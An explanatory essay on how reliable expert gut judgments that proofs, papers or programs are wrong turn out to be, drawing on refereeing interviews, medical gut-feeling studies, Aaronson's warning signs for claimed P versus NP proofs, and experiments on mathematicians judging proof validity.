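# How reliable are gut judgments that a technical result is wrong?

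## What a gut judgment of error is and how its reliability is measured

A gut judgment of error is a reader's judgment that a technical result is wrong, based on an overall impression, before the reader has found a specific mistake. The result can be a proof, a program, an experiment or a whole paper. Experts in many fields make such judgments. Sometimes a mistake is found days or years later, but the work may also be correct, and an unfamiliar method or clumsy prose may have put the reader off.

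How often each of these happens matters because proper checking is slow. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals. The mathematicians among them estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, and some had spent 50 hours on a single paper. If a judgment made in minutes were right often enough, people could use it to choose which results to check thoroughly, including results that AI systems produce.

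### Where the definition draws its lines

A located error is a specific step, line or claim that a reader has identified as mistaken. Once a referee can write that Lemma 4 fails for n = 2, anyone competent can test the objection without trusting the referee's instincts. A line-by-line check is a search for located errors, so it gives no verdict until the search is over. A checklist fixes the questions in advance, and two careful people who apply it should get the same answers.

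The clearest comparison between a checklist and a gut judgment comes from medicine. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022), 155 Spanish general practitioners filled in questionnaires on 1,487 patients, each right after seeing the patient. They recorded whether they had felt a "sense of alarm", meaning worry about the patient before finding any specific indication, and whether the patient had any symptom from a list associated with cancer, such as unintentional weight loss or a breast lump. Alarm was more common when a listed symptom was present (27% of patients against 16%), but each occurred without the other often enough to compare them. After adjustment for listed symptoms, age, sex and the type and length of the visit, alarm was still associated with about five times the odds of a serious diagnosis within two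 months, so the doctors were evidently noticing something that wasn't on the list.

A low opinion of a result's importance is easy to mistake for a gut judgment of error, since both can form in minutes. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) describes how editors at top mathematics journals first ask a senior expert for a "quick opinion". One editor expects this to take one to five minutes; another said that the experts "just sniff the paper". But the editors are asking about significance, and some tell the expert to assume that the proofs are correct. According to one editor, most rejected papers are turned down because they aren't interesting enough, rather than because they contain mistakes. A journal's rejections are therefore a poor record of what its referees believed to be wrong.

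Some cases are harder to classify. One mathematician told Greiffenhagen that readers tend to find mistakes by noticing that some little lemma "doesn't quite fit" with what they know of the area, then digging there. A referee at that stage knows where to look but hasn't found an error. The doubt counts as a gut judgment if the referee would already say that the paper is probably wrong. If the referee just marks the lemma for closer reading, the doubt is still only a suspicion. Researchers will collect many more suspicions if they ask "did anything worry you?" than if they ask "is it wrong?".

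Gaps in a proof need the same care. Referees often report that they cannot follow how one line leads to the next, and one wrote of such a gap, "I don't know how serious it is". The gap may be in the referee's understanding rather than in the proof. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles could easily answer most of the questions Katz emailed him, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he attended Wiles's lectures on the same material.

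A gut judgment that a result is wrong need not be quick, and it can persist through a long search for the error. An editor interviewed by Greiffenhagen could get no replies about a paper and eventually learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake. Another interviewee had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and the two still disbelieved it but could not say where it failed.

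A case from 2026 is hard to fit to the definition for a different reason. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) recounts submitting a sixty-page proof that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different perfect squares. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that this paper was very unlikely to be an exception. On the reviewer's advice, Fukui rewrote the argument in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof, but could not complete the last step. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, then assumed that their values are never squares. That does not follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

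Fukui calls the reviewer's verdict a forecast rather than a finding. Like a gut judgment, it came before anyone had located an error, but it was based almost entirely on the history of the problem rather than the manuscript. The measures below define that difference precisely.

The case also shows why a study has to define "wrong". Fukui's proof was incomplete, but the theorem may still be true. One mathematician Greiffenhagen interviewed withdrew a paper at the galley stage because of a serious mistake, and someone else proved the result two years later. A referee would have been right to doubt the original proof but wrong to doubt the theorem.

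### Tacit and articulable judgment

A reader who makes a gut judgment without being able to name the mistake may still be able to name the cue, which is the feature of the work or its presentation that raised the suspicion. For example, the reader might say, "This technique is too weak for a theorem that strong." The judgment is tacit when the reader cannot put the cues into words.

With effort, people can put into words the cues behind a gut judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Interviewers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite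 of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became part of a training programme.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of human judgment cannot be put into words. They trained models to predict human verdicts such as paper acceptances, merged code and accepted answers to mathematics questions. One model used only checks that a program can run. Another added written criteria that a language model applied, and a third learned directly from the full texts and past verdicts. The full-text model's advantage over the model with written criteria was 8–26% of the predictable signal in mathematics, 8–28% in software and 39% in the acceptance of academic papers. Spangher and colleagues do not go as far as calling this margin tacit knowledge, but they tested a series of other explanations and found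 that none accounted for it.

These verdicts are preferences, though, and preferences can differ greatly from correctness. In the mathematics data, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answers people accepted. Given one accepted and one unaccepted answer, the checks ranked the accepted one higher at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Figures based on these verdicts are therefore at best a hint about the reliability of error detection.

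### Counting hits and false alarms

Flagging a result means marking it as probably wrong. Recall is the share of wrong results that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that the judge flags. (Medical papers usually give specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) To decide how much to trust a flag, an editor also needs to know the judge's precision, the share of flagged results that are wrong. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all results under review that are wrong.

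Take 1,000 results and a judge with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 12%.

| | 100 of the 1,000 are wrong | 500 of the 1,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Correct results flagged | 108 | 60 |
| Precision | 60 of 168, or 36% | 300 of 360, or 83% |
| Errors among the unflagged | 40 of 832, or 5% | 200 of 640, or 31% |

The judge is equally good at telling wrong results from sound ones in both columns. In the first, nearly two in three flags fall on sound work because there is so much of it. Overall accuracy does not show this. When 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, the judge classifies 852 correctly, while a judge who never flags anything classifies 900 correctly and catches no errors.

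The likelihood ratio separates the judge from the pile. For a flag it is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 60/12 = 5, and it multiplies the odds that a result is wrong:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

With 100 wrong results, the odds that a result is wrong start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 5 to 9, which is the 36% in the table. With 500 wrong results, a flag raises the odds from even to 5 to 1, or 83%. A ratio of 1 means that a flag doesn't change the odds.

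Real gut judgments show the same pattern. The Spanish doctors' alarm had a recall of 59%, a false-alarm rate of 21% and a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Only 4.6% of their patients turned out to have a serious disease within two months, so precision was 12%. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with suspected serious bacterial infections, reports a similar likelihood ratio of 3.1.

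 In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, however, 46 of the 162 children had such an infection, and precision was 55%.

A reviewer like Fukui's, who distrusts every claimed proof of the magic-square problem, has a recall and a false-alarm rate of 100% on those proofs, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The verdict will nearly always be right, but it doesn't help identify any proof that is correct. The same habit would be informative on a mixed set of number theory papers, where claiming to prove the magic-square problem is itself a cue that a paper is wrong.

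Measuring reliability this way requires knowing which results were wrong. Experimenters can insert errors on purpose, though these may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Otherwise they have to wait for errors to be found, and the measured reliability depends on how long they wait. The Spanish doctors' patients had 64 serious diagnoses after two months and 116 after six. With the later count, the recall of the same recorded feelings fell to 49% and their precision rose to 18%. Patients who had caused alarm were also more likely to get laboratory tests (62% against 41%), which made their diseases more likely to be found and may have inflated the doctors' recall. Similarly, a referee's suspicion can make an error in a paper more likely to be found by prompting a closer read.

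### Confidence and agreement

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgment proves right. If a well-calibrated referee says "80% likely to be wrong" of fifty papers, about forty of them are wrong. A referee who knows that 10% of papers are wrong and says "10%" of every paper is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone tell which papers are wrong. Calibration can also be lost when the mix of papers changes. The judge in the table who attaches "83% sure" to each flag is calibrated on the second pile and badly overconfident on the first.

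Agreement between judges is much easier to measure than accuracy, because it requires no knowledge of the truth. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, (F − E)/(1 − E), where F is how often two judges agree and E is how often they would agree by chance. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewers that found a mean kappa of 0.17, which is low. Differences of taste cannot fully explain this, because the journal *PLOS ONE* tells reviewers to judge accuracy alone, and *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) still reports agreement among them of only 0.19 to 0.20, on a similar scale, in each of the first three rounds of review.

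The reviewers may be detecting errors despite their low agreement. Suppose two copies of the judge in the table, with independent mistakes, read the pile with 100 wrong results. They agree on 76% of results where chance would give 72%, so kappa is about 0.15, even though a flag from either judge multiplies the odds of error by five. Referees can also agree without detecting errors. Two referees who both flag all papers by unknown authors, and only those, have a kappa of 1, but their flags are worthless if unknown authors err no more often than famous ones.

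### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", meaning that a cue in the situation calls up a memory, which supplies the answer.

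It follows that the environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relations between features that someone could in principle identify and the outcomes that matter. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Stock picking lacks valid cues, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Environments in which the feedback misleads, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth called wicked, are worse still. His example is an early twentieth-century physician whose hunches about which patients would develop typhoid kept coming true because he infected them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

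Feeling certain does not make a judgment reliable when the two conditions are not met. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure that he could tell how officer candidates would perform, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. The two authors argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, and that flimsy information can be very consistent. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind develops only under specifiable conditions.

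Mathematics provides reliable cues for judgment, because the validity of a proof depends only on the argument and the results it cites, not on luck or measurement. An older review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, lists mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, alongside astronomers and livestock judges. But Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals may be expert at only some of their tasks. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing fraud. Similarly, mathematicians who are good at proving theorems may not be good at sensing when other people's proofs are wrong. They get plenty of practice on their own attempts that fail within a day, but authors remove the errors they can see before submitting a paper, so the remaining mistakes, as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees put it, "have to be hidden somewhere".

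Programmers probably get the best feedback of the groups discussed here, since a compiler or a test can expose a mistake in seconds. But most of that feedback goes to the person writing the code, and a reviewer who approves the change may never hear about a bug that appears months later. On Kahneman and Klein's account, programmers' hunches should be better for bugs that tests expose than for security holes that go unnoticed, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

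Reviewers of empirical papers are in the worst position to judge error, because much of what makes such a paper wrong lies outside the text, in the data or in chance. Experience does not seem to make up for this. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* reports that reviewers more than ten years past their medical residency wrote lower-quality reviews than younger ones. *Peer Review* describes a 14-year study at a specialty journal in which most reviewers' scores fell over time. Training has done little to help. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* reports that neither written feedback nor workshops improved later reviews, and that a self-taught package improved error detection only slightly, a gain that was gone after six months.

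Most of those scores measure the quality of the review rather than whether its verdict was correct. The written feedback consisted of comments and an editor's rating. Nobody told the reviewers which of the papers they had doubted turned out to be wrong, so the trials don't show whether the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein have in mind would work.

### Why referees seldom learn whether they were right

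That kind of feedback hardly exists in refereeing. Mathematics journals usually ask for one report, because a second would duplicate so much labour, so the referee has no colleague's verdict to compare with their own. If a wrong paper passes review, someone, often the author, typically finds the mistake when trying to use the result or prove it another way. That can take years, and whoever finds the mistake has little reason to tell an anonymous referee. Mistakes in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

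A false alarm is even harder to discover. If an editor rejects a sound paper because of a referee's doubts and another journal later publishes it, the first referee cannot tell whether the doubts were baseless, the author fixed the problem, or the next referee missed it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees recalled an editor who was ready to drop a paper after three rounds because the referee still could not tell whether it was true. A referee may easily take such a rejection as confirmation of the doubts that caused it.

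Referees get some feedback during revision. When a referee objects to a particular step, the author replies, often with a good answer. One referee wrote in the second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" But this feedback tests only doubts that the referee could link to a specific passage, and it comes from the author, who has the most to gain from dispelling them.

Proof checkers such as Lean could supply something better. Their results don't depend on who wrote the proof, and they can be fast. Fukui reports that when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as seventeen million lines of Lean, others rebuilt and certified it within a day. But Fukui's own paper took months to formalise, and most mathematics still reaches referees as prose. Even where a checker is available, referees will learn how reliable their hunches are only if somebody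 writes them down before the checker runs.

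## The cues that make experts suspect a result

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has published several of his hunches before anyone had located an error, largely because readers of his blog ask for his opinion whenever somebody claims to have solved a famous problem. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), he tries to explain how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether such a claim is worth reading. *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010) covers a single problem. He based both lists on experience and did not count how many correct and incorrect papers show each sign. He warns that a paper can fail some of the ten tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong.

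### Cues in the mathematics

Many of the examples concern P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently. In 3SAT, a standard example of an NP problem, the input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies them all. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method for 3SAT exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

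The check that Aaronson considers most important is whether an argument would prove too much. Suppose an author argues that 3SAT is hard because there are exponentially many ways to choose true and false, and ruling out each one takes time. The same reasoning applies word for word to 2SAT, which has two letters in each condition instead of three and which computers can solve efficiently. The argument must therefore contain a mistake, even if the reader cannot say where. Aaronson is "pretty sure" that every attempted proof he has seen fails this check. A reviewer who commented on *Ten Signs* had once raised the objection with an author, who replied that the lemma in question was true for 3SAT but false for 2SAT, because 2SAT has an efficient algorithm. That reply assumes that 3SAT has no efficient algorithm, which is what the author was trying to prove.

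A reader who sees that the argument looks as if it would carry over to 2SAT is making a gut judgment until they work through the comparison, which shows that the proof fails even though it doesn't locate the error.

Experts also suspect a claim that conflicts with a known impossibility result. Aaronson spent four months proving that a quantum computer needs at least a certain number of steps to find two inputs on which a function gives the same output. Afterwards, when the occasional paper claimed to do it in fewer steps, he could reject it without reading it. This cue is as reliable as the theorem, provided the reader is right that the theorem applies.

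Missing intermediate results are weaker evidence of an error, but they are easy to check for. A method strong enough to prove a hard statement should also prove some easier ones along the way. For example, P ≠ NP implies many easier statements, and nobody can prove most of those either. In *3 questions*, a 2010 MIT News interview, Aaronson describes a claimed proof as a jump of 20 or 30 steps beyond current knowledge, and says he first looks for steps one, two and three.

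Aaronson calls the tenth sign, techniques that seem too weak for the problem, the "slipperiest" of the ten but often the decisive one. He compares it to being blindfolded in Boston by a friend who drives for twenty minutes and then says you are in Beijing. You see pagoda roofs and can't immediately prove the friend wrong, but you are probably in Chinatown. This cue deserves trust because able people have already tried the standard techniques on any famous problem, and somebody would probably have succeeded if those were enough. The cue should be much less informative for an obscure problem that few people have attempted.

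Whether a paper seems to show a cue also depends heavily on who is reading. In 2002 a paper proved that computers can test efficiently whether a number is prime. One commenter on *Ten Signs* thought this correct paper showed three of the signs: no new idea, little use of earlier work, and weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed on all three. He saw a big new idea in the paper and thought the problem was already so close to being solved that modest tools might be enough.

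One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described a lemma that "doesn't quite fit", which is a smaller example of the same kind of cue. If a new lemma conflicts with older results, one of them is wrong, and the error is more likely to be in the lemma because other mathematicians have used the older results many times.

### Cues on the surface

Other cues require almost no understanding of the argument. The first of the ten signs is that the paper wasn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics. Aaronson estimates that this sign alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, though he names two physicists, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who made real ones without TeX. If the 60% were right and only 2% of correct papers lacked TeX, the likelihood ratio would be 30, far above the 2.8 for the Spanish doctors' alarm. The link with error is indirect, because it relies on the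 idea that someone who hasn't picked up the field's writing habits may not have picked up its methods either. An author can therefore remove the cue by learning TeX without fixing the mathematics, and language models now make it easy to remove most surface cues at once.

Tone can also make experts suspicious. Aaronson distrusts papers that laboriously define 3SAT, which experts already know, or that dwell on the philosophical meaning of the result. He takes the confident tone as a sign that the author doesn't know how many others have failed. A change of tone within the paper is a stronger warning sign. If the abstract has "we show" and the conclusion has "seems to work", the author probably has a plausibility argument instead of a proof.

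A sudden loss of detail also makes referees suspicious. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees wants to check every word once the write-up turns "a little lackadaisical". Mathematicians leave out routine steps on purpose, so brevity alone is weak evidence of an error, but an author who gives less detail at a difficult step may have been unable to do it. Aaronson is also wary of a proof without the usual sequence of lemmas, theorems and proofs. That structure makes mistakes easier to find, as dividing a program into modules does, so an author who doesn't use it has had less chance to find their own.

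Not every surface cue that readers report is well founded. When a claimed proof of P ≠ NP appeared in 2010, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2010) wrote that the talk of physics and statistics set off alarm bells. Aaronson refused to add physics to his list, because physicists had made many conjectures about random versions of SAT that mathematicians later proved. Poor presentation can also get a paper rejected even when nobody thinks it is wrong. Rowland's *How to referee a math paper* advises referees to stop reading and recommend rejection if a paper isn't polished enough, however good its results.

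### Deolalikar's proof and the $200,000 offer

Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs emailed his 2010 proof to 22 researchers on 6 August. One of them, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes his reaction in Computational Complexity's *But This One Is Different* (2010). He took a quick look, stopped at a sentence saying that whatever a certain logical language computes "must satisfy this model", and filed the paper in a folder called "Why Me?". The language describes exactly the problems in P, so the sentence amounts to a claim that efficient algorithms must behave in a particular way. Many failed proofs make this kind of claim, but an algorithm can work without using the meaning of the problem at all.

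Aaronson was on holiday and had not studied the 103-page manuscript. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t* he called it well written and competent about the history of the problem. He promised to add $200,000 of his own if Deolalikar won the million-dollar Clay prize for it. On 9 August, Lipton (2010) noted in *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* that nobody had yet had a chance to study the draft in full depth, so these verdicts came before it was checked. Terence Tao and many others put a great deal of work into checking it. When Lipton and Regan (2010) summarised the problems in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*, the comment thread on their previous post had passed 250 entries.

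Deolalikar's proof turned out to have two main problems. It relied on statistical properties of 3SAT that easy problems share, and the part that used logic to describe P contained serious mistakes. Aaronson had guessed the second problem as soon as he saw how heavily the proof relied on descriptive complexity, the field that links logic and computation. He was "almost embarrassed" by how little understanding had gone into the guess.

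A colleague, Paul Beame, asked Aaronson which earlier failures had taught him to distrust descriptive complexity. Aaronson recalled one from the late 1990s and thought there might have been another, unless he was "multiplying a single example". So the cue pointed to the right part of the paper, but it rested on one or two cases. Another commenter objected that the cue was unfair to the field, and Aaronson agreed, comparing it to profiling airport passengers.

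Aaronson may have reconstructed some of his reasons in hindsight. He published his eight signs after other people had found the flaws, and he apologised for not explaining himself at the start.

### Blum's proof

Norbert Blum's August 2017 claim is a harder test, because the paper looked good. Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, had held a record in the relevant field for over thirty years, and he explained in the paper how his argument got past the known barriers. Colin Wright thought the paper passed both of Aaronson's lists, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog.

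On 15 August Aaronson wrote that he would "again bet $200,000" against the proof, except that his previous offer had failed to stop people asking him about such things. He made no second bet, as he had to explain in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* (Aaronson, 2017), but a news story reposted in Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* presented his remark as willingness to bet. He did say that if nobody had refuted the proof by the end of the week, readers could come back and call him a closed-minded fool.

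Blum's argument was about circuits, which compute a yes-or-no answer from a string of bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. If some problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than any power of the input's length, then P ≠ NP. In the 1980s Alexander Razborov proved such a lower bound on size for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Blum claimed in Theorem 6 that whenever a certain refinement of Razborov's method gives a lower bound for monotone circuits, the same bound holds for circuits with NOT gates.

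Lipton (2017), in *On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP*, described a worry that he and Ken Regan had after a quick look at Blum's argument. Blum seemed to go through a circuit gate by gate, collecting information about the function f that it computes. But a circuit can compute a random function r and, separately, a function s that differs from r exactly where f is 1. The last gate then recovers f by comparing r with s. No earlier gate has any obvious connection with f, so it is hard to see what the earlier steps could reveal about it. This resembles Fortnow's objection to Deolalikar that a computation need not reflect the meaning of the problem. Lipton explicitly called this an issue and not a flaw, so it was a suspicion rather than a gut judgment of error.

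Other readers found a more decisive objection in a function that Éva Tardos constructed in the 1980s. The known methods for monotone circuits all give large bounds for Tardos's function, yet computers can calculate it efficiently. Theorem 6 would therefore imply that an easy function is hard, which is a more sophisticated version of the 2SAT objection. By 18 August, within Aaronson's deadline, experts agreed that the proof could not be repaired. That day an anonymous commenter on Lipton's post traced the failure to a "seemingly obvious" claim about which parts of a formula survive an approximation step. Blum withdrew the paper on 30 August, commenting "The proof is wrong", and later posted an explanation.

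Wright's verdict doesn't quite mean that the lists failed. The second of the eight signs is that a proof doesn't account for the known techniques for solving problems efficiently, and Aaronson names semidefinite programming as one of them. Tardos built her function from a quantity that can be calculated with that technique. Blum's paper arguably showed the sign, but a reader would have needed to think of Tardos's function to notice. Blum had discussed a simpler counterexample and explained why his method avoided it.

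Aaronson explains his own confidence differently. He says researchers can prove large bounds for monotone circuits only because these circuits are so much weaker than general ones on the problems in question, so a small change to the method was never likely to work for general circuits. He put the odds at 10,000 to 1. He adds that the theorems of the period reflect this understanding but don't completely capture it, which makes it at least partly tacit.

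### The JVG factoring paper

In March 2026, readers were asking Aaronson about an algorithm that Jesse, Victor and Gharabaghi had named JVG after themselves. Popular articles reported that it could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, with only 5,000 physical qubits. The existing quantum method, Shor's algorithm, factors a number N by computing the remainder of x^r divided by N for a huge range of values of r at once. JVG would instead compute these remainders on an ordinary computer and then load them into the quantum one.

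Aaronson's *The “JVG algorithm” is crap* refutes the factoring method in one step. The method precomputes a table over values of r, and the number of those values grows exponentially with the length of N, the number to be factored. For RSA-2048 the table would need more than 2^2000 entries, which no computer could ever finish computing. The method can look good only on tiny numbers. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, commented that bad factoring papers commonly fit curves to results at tiny sizes. Precomputation is not suspicious in itself, and Gidney described a standard technique that uses small tables to save quantum work.

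This verdict rested on a specific error, so it was not a gut judgment. But Aaronson then named two cues that might have warned a reader who knew nothing about quantum algorithms: the paper had appeared on Preprints.org instead of one of the repositories that specialists use, and reputable science news outlets had ignored it. A commenter pointed out that the first cue would wrongly cast suspicion on papers on HAL, a repository where French academics have to post their work.

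On 29 August 2017, the day before Blum withdrew his proof, his university, the University of Bonn, issued a press release titled *A further Millennium Problem solved!?* (2017). Despite the question mark, a layperson could easily have taken the university's interest as support for the proof.

### Where referees look

Referees also use cues to decide how to spend their time. Few of Greiffenhagen's interviewees read a paper line by line. Most look for the structure of the argument, decide which steps they could do themselves, and concentrate on the rest. One, given a 70-page paper on a well-known question, opens it at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Referees read closely when a result seems too strong or a method seems too weak. Greiffenhagen also cites the philosopher Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who compared results with what they already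 knew and mostly checked in detail only what looked surprising or suspicious.

Because of this habit, everyone can miss an error in a plausible passage. A referee who found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent told Greiffenhagen, "I simply believed the second part". Blum's mistake was in a claim that seemed obvious, the kind such a reader skips. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) offers a partial remedy. It argues that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each additional expert who finds no error makes a serious one less likely. Most mathematics journals use one referee, so they usually miss this benefit.

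### The author's name

Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote the paper and take this into account. Greiffenhagen's interviewees defend this as a way to save time, since an author whose papers have held up for years probably makes fewer mistakes and will bear most of the blame for any that remain. Referees check a specialist's work more closely when it is in a new area, and some authors are known for sloppy papers. But editors know that relying on reputation can fail when a very good mathematician makes a deep and subtle mistake in proving something that everybody already believes.

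Newcomers face extra scrutiny. "New authors are young, you don't trust them yet", one interviewee said. This may be reasonable if newcomers make more mistakes, but it also means that referees find more of the mistakes newcomers make, which can seem to confirm the distrust. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals, citing implicit bias. When it tried to introduce the practice in the 1970s, opponents argued that it would make refereeing impossible.

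Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians short proofs with some details left out. The researchers first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and later that a student had written them. Most accepted a colleague's argument but were more critical of the same text from a student. One said that her "default assumption" about a colleague's proof was that it should be correct. The study is small, all participants saw the colleague version first, and a teacher has good reason to demand more detail from a student. Because the gaps were harmless, the study shows that the supposed author affects how much readers forgive, but it doesn't show whether knowing the author helps them find errors.

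Aaronson admits that he would pay more attention to a surprising claim from Razborov than from a stranger, but he leaves authorship off his lists. In the later list, he explains that he does this out of fairness and because mathematicians have made catastrophic mistakes by judging credentials. Judging Blum's claim by his record would also have given the wrong answer.

### Why famous successes give no accuracy rate

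Aaronson quickly reached the right verdict on Deolalikar and Blum, but almost any sceptic would have done the same. On 9 August 2010 the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *P ≠ NP?*, also bet against Deolalikar's proof, without giving a mathematical reason. A commenter on Computational Complexity pointed to a list of 59 claimed solutions of P versus NP. Anyone who had rejected them all unread, on the same grounds as Fukui's reviewer, would have a perfect record so far. Aaronson describes the experts' reaction to a new claim as "oh boy, not another one", and says this shows only that they know the history.

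There is also no known correct proof of P ≠ NP, so nobody knows how often experts would wrongly flag one. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. Experts have dismissed correct results on other problems, and a list of successful hunches omits those cases.

Success on famous problems also would not carry over to ordinary refereeing, where Greiffenhagen's interviewees rarely came across a mistake that destroyed the main result. If 2% of submissions have a fatal mistake, and those submissions are five times as likely to be flagged as the rest, a flagged submission has only about a 9% chance of having a fatal mistake.

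People also remember the experts who turned out to be right. Lipton wrote in his first post on Deolalikar that he was "certainly hopeful", and a Stanford mathematician reacted positively to Blum's paper, but neither response became well known. Aaronson believes that many or most complexity theorists doubted Deolalikar as quickly as he did and kept quiet. He may be right, but nobody polled them at the time. Even readers with good records miss errors in their own work. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls four substantive errors in his published work that students and colleagues had to point out.

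## How well mathematicians tell valid proofs from invalid ones

Experiments don't favour the hunches that people remember, because researchers choose the proofs and count every verdict. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University and asked whether each proof was valid. The readers could take as long as they wanted, and cameras hidden in the screen recorded where they looked.

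These verdicts are considered judgments, not gut ones, because someone who has read a ten-line proof at leisure has usually either found a mistake or decided that there isn't one. A first impression of the same proofs would probably be less accurate, and refereeing is much harder than judging proofs this short, so the results give a rough upper limit on the accuracy of gut judgments.

The first four proofs all concern the same theorem: if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

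| Proof | Possible objection | Mathematicians who called it invalid (of 12) | Undergraduates who called it invalid (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claim that a number one above a multiple of 3 is divisible by 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Clumsy writing | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Missing key step | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | Circular argument | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | Unstated assumptions about calculus | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | False claim about prime factors | 12 | 10 |

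### Clear mistakes and false alarms

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes, and the mathematicians flagged them 36 times out of 36. The undergraduates flagged them 26 times out of 54, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

Proof 6 is the most interesting of these because its theorem is true, so nobody could have rejected it by doubting the conclusion. It is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. If there were only finitely many, their product plus 4 would also leave remainder 1, and none of them would divide it. The proof then relies on the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would give a contradiction. That claim is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3.

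A perfect score on three proofs is weaker evidence than it looks. The same 12 people read the same three proofs, so their 36 verdicts are not independent. Even if they were, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%.

The false-alarm rate is harder to establish because it requires a proof that everyone accepts as correct. The best candidate is Proof 2. Annie and John Selden, who used the first four proofs in a 2003 study of students, called it "the real thing". Five of the 12 mathematicians still rejected it. Weber had tested eight other mathematicians on the same proof in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008). In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos combined the two groups and reported that 14 of the 20 accepted it. If the Seldens are right that the proof is valid, the false-alarm rate was 30%, which is high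 for an elementary proof of a few lines.

Some of those rejections were probably for poor presentation. One mathematician complained that the author had "most of the ingredients" but had not put them in the right order. The researchers had also told the participants that students wrote the first four proofs, and Davies and colleagues found that mathematicians are less forgiving of students' proofs.

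Proof 3 goes from "3 divides n times n" straight to "3 divides n" without giving the reason, which is that 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Without that reason, the argument would also prove something false, like the failed proofs that Aaronson tests against 2SAT. With 4 in place of 3, the same lines would show that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n², which is false for n = 2. The Seldens judged the proof invalid, and 12 of the 20 mathematicians agreed. The other eight may have missed the gap, or they may have thought the reason too familiar to need stating.

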